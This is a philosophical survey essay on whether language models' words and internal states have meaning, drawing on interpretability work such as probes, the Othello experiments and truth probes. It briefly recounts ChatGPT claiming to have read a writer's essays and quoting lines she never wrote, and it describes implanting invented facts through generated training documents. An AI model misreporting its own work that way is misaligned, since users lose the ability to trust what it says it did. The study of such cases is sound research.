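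The meaning of a model's words may also come from its designers' intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends this view with the example of a thermostat that displays a temperature of 70.3 degrees. The thermostat intends nothing, but its makers designed it to state truths about the temperature, and it does so even if nobody has ever thought about that reading. Similarly, a bank's computer can send a message to "Samuel" that refers to one customer rather than his son of the same name, although no employee is thinking of either. The essay adds that an exact copy of a language model that came into existence by accident, as Swampman did, would state no truths.

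The makers of a thermostat decide which temperature each number on the display stands for, but as Stone and Stojnić point out, nobody at an AI company decides what "those pieces" will refer to in a reply to a user. One could reply that a general intention is enough, such as the intention that the system's words be English. But Lederman and Mahowald imagine one team building a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team building the same model to be a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model could produce meaningful text. So designers' intentions may help to explain what some outputs mean, but they probably don't determine whether an output is meaningful.

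### Ersatz meaning

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, we need to explain why people learn so much from words that mean nothing. They compare a chatbot's output with an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like Sita's sentence about the bat. The trail has no meaning, but anyone who reads English will automatically find one in it. In their view, readers in effect pretend that a competent speaker produced the words, and the result is what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. There is no fact about what "bat" means in the reply, but readers have good reason to take it as a word for the animal, because they are then more likely to learn something true.

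Stone and Stojnić think that we cannot properly criticise chatbots without attributing meaning to their words. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Without retrieving the essays, it praised them, claimed to have read every word, and quoted lines she had never written. To call these claims false, we have to assume that they mean something. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the claims are false on their most natural interpretation, much as someone might say that a character in a novel is lying. The fact that we criticise chatbots therefore does not decide between the two views.

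The ant is a poor comparison for a different reason. If the ant's trail spells out "There is a bat in the window", that is a coincidence, and nobody should expect to learn anything from the next trail. A chatbot's answers about bats are often correct because people who knew about bats wrote the texts it was trained on. This connection does not guarantee that the answers are meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald describe a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rainy days, with a croak that sounds like "rain". People could learn about the weather from the frog, but it would not be speaking English. Its croak, unlike a chatbot's use of "rain", has no connection with the English word.

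### Planning a rhyme

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that models lack suitable attitudes is partly about how models work, and researchers can test some of it. They say that if a model has any implicit intentions, they are intentions to predict tokens, because its training rewards this. But a system's states need not be about whatever shaped the system. Smith's desire for coffee is about coffee, even though natural selection favoured Smith's ancestors for having offspring.

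In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found that a model can prepare for a word well before producing it. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Patterns of activation associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the end of the first line, before the model had produced any of the second.

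When the researchers then suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also added a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". So the patterns influenced the ending and the words that led up to it, rather than only indicating how the line would end.

Such a state resembles an intention in that it concerns something that has not happened yet and affects the steps that lead there. Philosophers often add that an intention commits a person to an outcome, so that she stops considering options that conflict with it. Stone and Stojnić doubt that a chatbot's training produces anything like that commitment. The rhyming study does not settle this, because two candidate words were active at once and the researchers did not test how firmly the model kept to either. It also covered only one model and an unusually constrained task.

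Even a firm plan to end a line with "rabbit" would not be a communicative intention, since it concerns a word rather than what a reader will believe. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only an implicit intention, which a model would have if a thought about rabbits explained why it produced the word. But the researchers could have got the same results if the pattern had represented only the word's spelling and sound. To find out whether the model has such a thought, we would need to know what gives its states their contents and whether those states include anything like beliefs.

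### What changes if the reduction fails

The objections to intention-based semantics, such as those about unused sentences and unpronounced words, give us good reason to reject the argument that a word's meaning consists in its producer's intentions, that language models have none, and that their words therefore mean nothing. Someone who accepted Grice's and Lewis's accounts could also reject this argument, because those accounts explain what a signal means in a community by what people there generally do with it. Such a person could say that a chatbot's words mean what they mean in English, for the same reason that Carl's flashes had a meaning.

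But Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not need the reduction, because they claim only that intentions and other attitudes are necessary for meaning, as oxygen is necessary for a fire. They could accept that grammar or the structure of the brain also helps to determine what sentences mean, and still hold that no use of a sentence means anything unless its producer has the right attitudes.

Whether a language model's words have meaning depends largely on whose intentions are necessary. Almost everyone agrees that no words would be meaningful in a world that had never contained a thinking creature. Chatbots meet this condition because people with intentions wrote most of the text they learnt from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need the stronger claim that intentions must lie behind each use. But they accept that photocopies are meaningful, so they have to allow that intentions can give words meaning indirectly,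 through a process that preserves meaning. They then disagree with Lederman and Mahowald about whether training preserves enough of it. It probably does for ordinary sentences such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain". When the context doesn't settle which meaning an ambiguous sentence has, there may be no fact about which it is.

None of this shows that the chatbot itself means anything. The cases of diarists and poets suggest that a speaker can mean something without intending to communicate, but on Devitt's view the speaker must still intentionally express a thought. If Smith's chatbot has no state with the content that Madrid is the capital of Spain, it does not have that thought to express, even if its sentence is true and in good English.

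## Whether conceptual role gives a model's internal states content

Some versions of conceptual role semantics explain content entirely through relations among states inside the thinker, so they seem to allow a model to have a state about Madrid without ever having had any contact with the city.

### Relations without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, used conceptual role to answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument. They objected that Bender and Koller simply assume that meaning depends on reference. People can reason about a king of San Francisco, although there isn't one. They would also recognise a glass stamp or an online-only stamp, although they have probably never considered either. Piantadosi and Hill explain that a postage stamp is, roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it,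 so the concept depends on its links to *payment*, *letter* and *delivery*. On their view, a model that assigns a high probability to people attaching stamps to letters has acquired part of the concept.

They took the theory from Block but, unlike him, do not treat reference as a separate factor. They regard it as one optional aspect of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not others. A model that has learnt only from text would have a poorer concept of a coconut than an islander has, but it would still have one, just as people had a concept of water before they knew any chemistry.

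Piantadosi and Hill thought that whether predicting text could produce the right relations was an empirical question. They cited what models could do, such as extending stories and answering factual questions, and the geometry of the models' vectors. For example, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on text tend to assign similar vectors to the names of similar colours, with a modest but statistically significant match to human colour space. Piantadosi and Hill suggested that text can reveal such relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, much as the moon's movements can reveal how gravity works.

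This is evidence that models contain some of the right structure, but two vectors can be close together without their closeness affecting what the model does. On Block's account, a state's role consists in its causes and effects, so we would also need to know that the model's later computations depend on how close the vectors are. Piantadosi and Hill also claim that having the right relations lets a thinker determine what a word refers to. Newman's objection and the interpretation that swapped Felix and Rex are reasons to doubt this.

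### The AND gate

Conceptual role theory should work best for logical words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant, for the sake of argument, that it is right about "and", and that a model's inputs and outputs conform to the word's introduction and elimination rules. They still deny that the model means anything by "and". The rules use the letters A and B as placeholders, and describe conjunction only if we replace the letters with something that expresses a proposition. An electronic AND gate has the same structure, since its output voltage is high if both input voltages are high, and low otherwise. But the gate might be part of an electrical panel in which nothing expresses a proposition.

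We can take the argument further, because the gate's structure does not even favour "and" over "or":

| First input | Second input | Output | Reading high as 1 | Reading low as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

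If 1 stands for truth, the fourth column is the truth table for "and" and the fifth is the truth table for "or", but both columns describe the same gate. Adding more gates does not settle which function the gate computes, because we can relabel a whole circuit consistently. The relabelling also turns every OR gate into an AND gate, and it leaves NOT gates unchanged.

The best reply is that the relabelling is harmless once the gate is connected to something else. Suppose a machine uses the gate to order stamps from a shop. One input is high when the shop is open, the other is high when the shop has stamps, and the machine places an order only when the output is high. On the natural reading, a high output represents that the shop is open and has stamps. If we read high as false but do not change what the inputs are about, the machine misrepresents the shop every time and still gets its stamps.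 To avoid this, we have to say that the inputs are about whether the shop is shut and whether it has run out. A high output then represents that it is false that the shop is shut or out of stamps, which is equivalent to saying that the shop is open and has stamps.

This reply relies on connections with a shop, so someone who thinks internal relations are enough cannot use it. But it helps Harman and anyone else who includes perception and action in conceptual role. Against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own version of the argument, a conceptual role theorist can deny that A and B must have contents before "and" can have one, because Lewis's technique lets us define a whole group of states together. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that none of a model's states expresses a proposition, but the gate does not show this. For that they rely on their earlier arguments, including the mistaken claim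 about the vector for "bat".

### From similar structure to reference

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks the words of language models have more than inferential meaning. In his view, the structure of the models' vectors is similar enough to the structure of the world, or at least to other representations of it, for their words to refer to things.

His main evidence is that researchers can match the vectors for words in two languages without any translations to start from. Suppose that the distances between three English words and between three French words are as follows:

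- dog to cat, 2; cat to car, 6; dog to car, 7
- chat to chien, 2; voiture to chat, 6; voiture to chien, 7

Only one way of pairing the words preserves all the distances, and it pairs "dog" with "chien". Real vectors match only roughly, but researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries this way. They have also matched the vectors of language models with those of systems that process images. Søgaard argues that such matching would be impossible if models had only inferential meaning, so they must have some kind of reference too.

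The first step of this argument is doubtful. If English and French speakers reason about dogs in similar ways, we should expect the two patterns to match even if each reflects only inference. The match with images is better evidence, because real dogs helped cause the photographs. But the researchers connect the two systems, so the match shows how one could link a language model's vectors with dogs, not that they are already linked. Søgaard himself calls this "weak" referential semantics, because it relates a model only to other representations, and distinguishes it from a "strong" kind that involves the world.

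Søgaard has a reasonable reply to Newman. The relation between a model's vectors is one the model uses, not one somebody made up afterwards to fit. Søgaard also requires the relations to be recognisable, such as being a kind of something or being earlier than something. This excludes the relation we invented for the teaspoon and the Moon, but only because some relations now count as better candidates than others, as Lewis proposed. Søgaard accepts a mixed view, on which structure may settle what colour words refer to, but what names refer to depends more on chains of communication.

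### When a correspondence could ground content

Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, agrees that similar structure can help explain content, but only if the system exploits it. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations. The colours of the neurons in someone's brain might vary in a pattern that happens to match something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to those colours. Second, the match must help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

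Some evidence suggests that models meet the first condition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that when models answer questions about capital cities, they add a particular vector at certain layers. When the researchers took this vector from a case where the model went from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing "China", the answer tended to shift towards "Beijing". However, the intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

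The second condition is harder to assess, because the use of colour words has a structure that resembles that of the colours. A model might succeed by tracking the words alone, in which case the match with the colours would be a side effect. What counts as success also depends on the model's task. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, "Warsaw" would be the wrong answer to a question about the capital, but it would still be a good prediction of what people would write next.

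Williams uses Shea's theory to decide which task a model has, so he looks at what its training reinforced. Training a model to predict text rewards likely continuations whether or not they are true. Further training on people's ratings rewards answers partly because they are true or helpful, so it can give a model the task of getting things right. A model trained only to predict text might still represent the world in order to do so, but this would need separate evidence.

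If the raters all believed that the capital was still Warsaw, they would reward "Warsaw", so their ratings may reinforce agreement with raters rather than truth. Tasks with checkable results seem better suited to Williams's purpose, because a computer program can fail its tests whatever anyone believes about it.

Williams also proposes an experiment based on cases where patterns of word use differ from the facts. Canberra is Australia's capital, for example, but people probably mention Sydney together with Australia more often. Researchers could adjust a model's vectors to match the facts about capitals more closely, then adjust them to match patterns of word use, and see which change improved its performance more. Chen and colleagues (2023) did something similar when they pushed the activations for cities away from the cities' true coordinates, which made two models worse at naming the country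 each city is in. But they did not also try pushing the activations away from patterns of word use, so it is unclear whether the models relied on the match with the coordinates or the match with word use.

Piantadosi and Hill hold that we cannot work out what a system means from its training data or training objective, whereas on Williams's account we have to consider its training. Søgaard raises an objection to views like Williams's, directed at philosophers who think that only chatbots refer to things. Suppose that a model already answers so well that further training on conversations leaves every weight unchanged. The models before and after this training are identical, yet apparently only the second refers to anything. Søgaard finds this absurd. Someone who already thinks that history can make such a difference, as in the case of Swampman, will not be persuaded. But it is uncomfortable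 to say that training which changed nothing gave a model its contents.

### What a complete record leaves open

When we are unsure what a frog's brain state represents, we can always attribute our uncertainty to ignorance of the brain. We can do this much less with language models, because a researcher who has a model's weights and an input can calculate every activation, change any of them, and calculate the effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine scientists who could record and alter any activity in a brain as precisely as they liked, and point out that people who study artificial networks are often in this position already, limited only by computing power.

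Suppose two researchers have all this information about a model and still disagree about whether one of its states represents that it is raining. They may disagree because they don't know enough about the people who wrote its training texts. But if they also agree about everything outside the network, they have no causes or effects left to discover. They then disagree about how causes and effects determine content, which is the causal-role problem, and recording more activations will not settle it.

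A complete record may contain billions of numbers, so the researchers could still have missed a simpler pattern in it. They might hope to find the algorithm the network follows and then read the contents of its states from the algorithm's steps. However, it is not always clear which algorithm a network follows. In a version of one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, four cards lie on a table, and a circuit has to output "yes" if both the left pair and the right pair match, or if neither pair does.

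- In circuit 1, one unit is on if the left pair matches, another is on if the right pair matches, and the answer is "yes" if the two units agree.
- In circuit 2, one unit is on if the left pair matches, another is on if the correct answer is "yes", and the answer simply copies the second unit.

No single unit in circuit 2 shows whether the right pair matches. But the right pair matches exactly when the two units agree, so if we count their agreement as a state of the circuit, we can describe circuit 2 as following the same algorithm as circuit 1. If we change this state by flipping the second unit, the answer changes as it should under that algorithm. Yet the first unit of circuit 2 has no effect on the answer.

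In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) investigated what happens if we allow any such redescription. In the standard test, researchers run a network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Before the replacement, they can redescribe the activations using a reversible function called an alignment map.

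Sutter and colleagues proved that for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some alignment map makes the two match perfectly. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions: the possible inputs are countable, different inputs produce different activations at each layer, every output is reachable from every layer, and the algorithm's steps fit into the order of the network's computation. Roughly, because the activations preserve which input the network received, a complicated enough map can use this information to imitate the algorithm.

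They then tried to find such maps in practice, on tasks that included a numerical version of the card problem. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, two of the algorithms they tested fitted the early layers of a small network much better than the third layer. With non-linear maps, both fitted almost perfectly in every layer. A third algorithm scored only about 50 per cent with every kind of map, which they put down to the maps not being powerful enough. But the most complicated maps scored over 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights.

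The other task used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the two names appear in the same order both times, and then chooses a name. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. They also matched it to the two smallest models, which never learn the task, though less well after training. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. They suggest that a good match may reflect the map's flexibility more than the network's computation.

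### Restrictions on the maps

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance. The restriction is also principled, because each layer of a network begins by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding them up, so the next layer could easily use any information that a linear map can extract. A non-linear map may extract something that the network never could. However, there is growing evidence that models encode some information non-linearly, and linear maps would miss it.

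Linear maps don't always avoid the problem either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although gender has no such effect in English.

One could also require each step of the algorithm to have its own part of the network. This is an additional requirement because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains, every intervention can have matching effects in a network and an algorithm without showing where the network represents each variable. The requirement excludes circuit 2, where no separate unit stands for the right pair, but only if we do not redescribe the units first.

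Geiger and colleagues think we should judge a proposed algorithm partly by how well it helps us predict and explain a network's behaviour in new cases. This seems right, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work for new inputs. They did test their maps on inputs they had kept back, but these were of the same kind as the ones they used to find the maps.

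Even if we knew exactly which algorithm a network followed, we might not know what its states represent. In the case of Juana and Kristi, one state distinguishes texts where the names come in the same order twice from texts where the order changes. That state could be about the order of two words or about which of two women gave away a mango, and the algorithm would be the same in both cases.

### Whether different models can share a content

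If every connection helped to fix content, as extreme holism implies, no two models would share any contents, and one more training step would change all of a model's contents. But two systems can share a role even if their connections differ. For example, an engineer can make an AND gate from a single component or from OR gates and NOT gates, and both versions give the same output for every input. Two models might also share a role if we ignored enough detail, though we would have to say how much to ignore. If we ignored everything except a model's answers, the model would have the same contents as an enormous table of those answers.

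*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks by reducing each one to a simpler causal description. We can usually map a network onto such a description in more than one way, so whether two networks match may depend on which mappings we choose.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained a small network to convert one model's activations into another's. For three pairs of models, the converted activations were closest to the second model's own activations for the right question in 45 to 50 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for guessing among the 20 questions. He then inserted the converted activations while the second model was writing an answer. For one pair, the text was closest to the right question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when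 he inserted activations for a wrong question. For the other two pairs, the text was not closest to the right question in any trial.

This is a small experiment with one weak positive result, and Cárdenas Piepereit claims only to have transferred a vehicle, not its meaning. His caution is justified, because the small network itself may have produced much of the result, as the complicated maps seem to have done for Sutter and colleagues.

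Content may depend on more than a model's activations, so even a better result would not settle whether the models shared a content. If a model's words and internal states both get their reference from the people who wrote its training texts, two models with very different connections could both have states about Peano. Two models with identical weights could also have states about different people, as the case of English* suggests.

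## What experiments show about a model's internal states

Researchers can test whether some of a language model's activations represent a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, without having a reduction of content. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions to check. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding took these conditions from ideas that several rival theories of content share and does not offer them as a definition.

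### Finding information with a probe

To check the first condition, the researcher runs the model on thousands of sentences, records the activations at one layer and labels each sentence "singular" or "plural". She then keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a probe, usually a very small network, to predict the labels from the activations. Finally, she tests the probe on new sentences.

If Z is the property and h the activations, a successful probe gives a minimum for how much information h carries about Z:

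I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L

H(Z) is how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the activations, H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and L is the probe's average loss. If half the sentences have singular subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the label. A probe with a high loss shows very little, because the activations might contain the information in a form the probe missed.

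Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that if representing something just means carrying information about it, then nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But carrying information is a weak requirement. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, under the mild assumption that different sentences always produce different activations. Processing a sentence cannot add information about the property, and under this assumption it loses none. In this sense an encrypted letter contains all the information in the original, even if nobody can read it.

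Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the best probe they can find. Harding prefers small, linear probes because the model's later layers could plausibly extract information similarly. They are answering different questions, since a powerful probe gives a better estimate of how much information is present, while a simple one gives better evidence that the model could use it. As with Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps, a complicated probe may also perform most of the computation that researchers attribute to the model.

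### Testing use and error

A probe can't show that the model uses the information, so the researcher also has to change the activations. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent after "The man with the children". If the model uses the information about number and she removes it, both probabilities should move towards 50 per cent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, it has changed tense but still distinguishes singular from plural, so the result doesn't support her hypothesis.

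It is hard for the researcher to remove only the information she is targeting. The same activations may also carry information about which words belong together, and if her change scrambles that too, the model may get the verb wrong for that reason instead. Harding therefore requires probes for other properties to give nearly the same predictions before and after the change. Nobody can check every other property, so the evidence that the model uses the targeted information is always a matter of degree.

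To illustrate the third condition, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. Perhaps it represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could change the activations until her probes classify the word as a noun, and leave everything else unchanged. If BERT now accepts the sentence, it had probably misrepresented the word. Misrepresenting a word differs from having no representation of parts of speech, which would leave nothing to correct.

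Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects the third. He argues that the accuracy of a representation does not by itself explain success or failure. For example, a driver with an accurate map can still get lost, and one with a bad map can arrive by luck. He also objects that Harding ties each representation to a particular task, which makes the representation less useful for explaining what a model does in other tasks.

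Yetman may be right that researchers can detect a representation without first finding a case where it is wrong. But a theory of content has to allow for error, as the disjunction problem showed, and Harding's test doesn't explain what makes something an error. The researcher decides in advance that "noun" is the right label for "waltzes". So if a state represents parts of speech, the test can support the claim that it misrepresents them, but the test cannot establish that the state is about parts of speech.

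### A model that learnt Othello from lists of moves

These problems are easier to study in a game, where researchers know all the relevant facts. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. The discs are black on one side and white on the other. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the player then turns the trapped discs over.

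In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from millions of randomly generated Othello games. Each move was the name of a square, and the model was never shown the board or told the rules. When it predicted the next move, its top choice was illegal only about 0.01 per cent of the time. It did almost as well on games with an opening move excluded from its training data, so it had not simply memorised games.

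Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, but slightly more complicated probes were wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. The complicated probes were wrong about a quarter of the time on a model with random weights, so they were not simply computing the board's state themselves.

The interventions were more revealing. Li and colleagues adjusted the model's activations for a position until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68, when the model was still predicting moves for the original board, to 0.12. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in the model's training.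 Later research supports the account in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT (2025)*, in which the model first updates a record of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

### Mine or yours, black or white

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that linear probes work after all if the discs are labelled differently. Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" or "white". They had 3.5 million games to train on, but the probes needed only about 100,000 examples. On 1,000 new games, the probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer. Nanda and colleagues could also change the model's moves by adding a vector to its activations. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh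 et al., 2023) independently found the same thing, even in a model with a single layer.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter. For a given disc, let m be 1 if it is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let b be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when m and b have the same sign. A linear probe that had only m and b to work with would calculate a score,

score = αm + βb + γ

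and classify the disc as black if the score was positive. The score must be positive when m and b are both 1 and when they are both −1. Adding those two scores gives 2γ, so γ must be positive. But the score must be negative in the other two cases, and adding those scores also gives 2γ, so γ must be negative. No linear probe can meet both requirements. A more complicated probe can, because it can in effect multiply m by b.

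The rules of the game suggest why a model would learn to keep track of "mine" and "yours". Players of both colours trap the opponent's pieces between their own, so the model can use the same rule on every turn. If it tracked black and white instead, it would need one rule for black's turns and another for white's.

To test whether a state of the model means that a disc is mine or that it is black, we can add the same vector on black's turn and on white's. The information in the activations is not enough to decide, because the number of moves so far usually determines whose turn it is, so the activations carry information about both. On black's turn, a vector that changes a disc from "mine" to "yours" also changes it from black to white, so this intervention alone fits either interpretation. On white's turn, the same vector changes the disc from white to black. The vector has the same effect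 on every turn only if we describe the effect in terms of "mine" and "yours".

This favours "mine or yours" on theories that explain content through a state's use. On Millikan's theory, for instance, the state's content depends on what has to be true for the later layers to do their job. They produce legal moves when the state matches whose disc it is, and the disc's colour matters only because of its connection to whose disc it is. A conceptual role theorist could give the same answer, since the state leads to the same kinds of prediction whenever a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The two descriptions are also less opposed than they seem, because on black's turn "my disc" and "the black disc" pick out the same disc, much as "I" and "Ned Block" pick out the same man when Block is speaking.

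Other rival interpretations are harder to exclude. The state might mean that a disc can form one end of a line that traps others, rather than that it belongs to the player about to move. Under the rules, these are the same discs in every position, so no intervention on the board could distinguish the two contents. The same problem arises in deciding whether a frog's internal state represents frog food or small, dark, moving things, but here we can record every activation in the system.

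The lack of a physical board in the randomly generated games is little reason to doubt that the state is about a board. Two people who play Othello by post without a board are still playing Othello, and the list of moves determines every fact about the position. In this respect the experiments are a poor guide to whether a model can represent rain, because no collection of texts determines whether it is raining.

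*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the research to seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Yuan and Søgaard matched the models' states to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models had learnt very similar features. They did the matching without labelled examples, which helps answer the worry that a probe finds the board only because someone trained it with the right answers.

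The similarity between the models is weaker evidence about what their states mean, because they could all have learnt the same feature whether it was about colours or about which disc belonged to whom. Similarity between larger models can also be accidental. Landau and Keren report a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of accidental correlations grows as models get bigger. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the similarity that others had reported between large models disappeared.

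### Functions acquired in training

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that training can give a model's states the functions that teleosemantics requires. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain the argument in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Training is a kind of selection, because it keeps changes to the weights that improve the model's performance, so it can give a state a function that the state may fail to perform. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states can be about the world, and not just about words, only if the model's task involves the world. They and Williams think that training on people's ratings helps give models such tasks.

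The argument works well for Othello because training rewarded only legal moves, so it is clear what the states were for. For a chatbot, it is less clear which process gives a state its function. Williams considers different kinds of training, but people also often get a model to do something new by putting a few examples in a prompt, and Harding notes that it is unclear whether this counts as such a process. Developers also abandon whole models that perform badly, which is another sort of selection.

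*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu 2026) sets a stricter standard, on which a state represents something in the full sense only if a mismatch counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. After training, nothing in the Othello model registers that a move was illegal. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a heart can fail to pump even if nothing in the body detects the failure. This seems right, although it means that the standard for error comes from the model's past.

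Beckmann and Queloz discuss a pattern of activation that Adly Templeton and colleagues found in a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in 2024. The pattern responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It might have stood for bridges or famous landmarks in general, so Templeton's team checked that it was strongest only when the Golden Gate Bridge appeared in the text or image. When they fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge.

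The pattern's response to pictures is good evidence that it does not just stand for the bridge's name. The intervention shows that the pattern can affect what the model writes, but a state far outside its normal range may have effects that it never has within that range. The model's strange claim is also not a clear case of misrepresentation, because the researchers produced the state themselves, just as the surgeon activated HORSE with an electrode.

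### Whether a probe can detect truth

If a model has states about discs and bridges, it might also have a state that distinguishes true sentences from false ones. Such a state would be useful, because it might reveal when a chatbot gives an answer that conflicts with its own information. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe to find one, using sentences that they had labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues had already proposed a method that needed no labels. They wrote out each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities p and q that made this quantity small:

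(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is small if the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if the probe assigns a clearly higher probability to one of them.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods and found that they failed in basic ways. Probes trained on ordinary sentences often did badly on sentences containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also pointed out that properties other than truth can satisfy the formula. If most people believe that bats are blind, a probe for common belief would give "Bats are blind" a value close to 1 and its negation a value close to 0. A probe for truth should give the opposite values, but both probes would satisfy the formula.

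Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the problem with negation in 2024. They found that one direction in a model's activations indicates whether a sentence is true, while a second does so for ordinary sentences but reverses for negated ones. Here is a toy version, with one number for each direction:

| Sentence | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
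| "Paris is in Italy" | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| "Paris is not in Italy" | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in France" | −1 | 2 | 1 |

A probe trained only on sentences like the first two may learn to add the numbers and classify positive sums as true. It will then misclassify both negated sentences. A probe trained on all four kinds of sentence can learn to use the first number alone. Bürger and colleagues distinguished simple true sentences from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy by separating the two directions. So the early failures do not show that models lack a state connected with truth.

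The better probes also do more than measure how likely a sentence is to appear in a text. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that for some sets of negated sentences, a model gave the true ones lower probabilities than the false ones, yet probes could still pick out the true ones. The probes may still be detecting what most people would agree with, rather than what is true. People rarely write "Paris is not in Italy", for example, but almost everyone would agree with it. To distinguish truth from common opinion, we need to test probes on sentences that most people are wrong about.

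### What it would take to find a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for treating a state as something like a belief:

- accuracy: the state should classify sentences correctly where we would expect the model to have the right information;
- coherence: it should respect logical connections, such as those between a sentence and its negation;
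- uniformity: it should work in the same way for geography, medicine and every other subject;
- use: it should affect what the model does.

These criteria combine Harding's concern with use and the interpretationist idea that a creature's beliefs must mostly make sense together. Accuracy is the least straightforward criterion because beliefs can be false, so a probe that detected truth perfectly would be bad at detecting belief. If a model has wrongly learnt that bats are blind, a probe for its beliefs should classify "Bats are blind" with the sentences the model treats as true.

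In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues trained models on many generated documents that took an invented fact for granted, then tested whether the models treated it like an ordinary fact. Often they did. The invented fact affected their answers to questions several steps removed from it, they kept to it when challenged directly, and linear probes classified it as true. When an invented fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world, the models gave it up more easily, and probes could often distinguish it from real facts.

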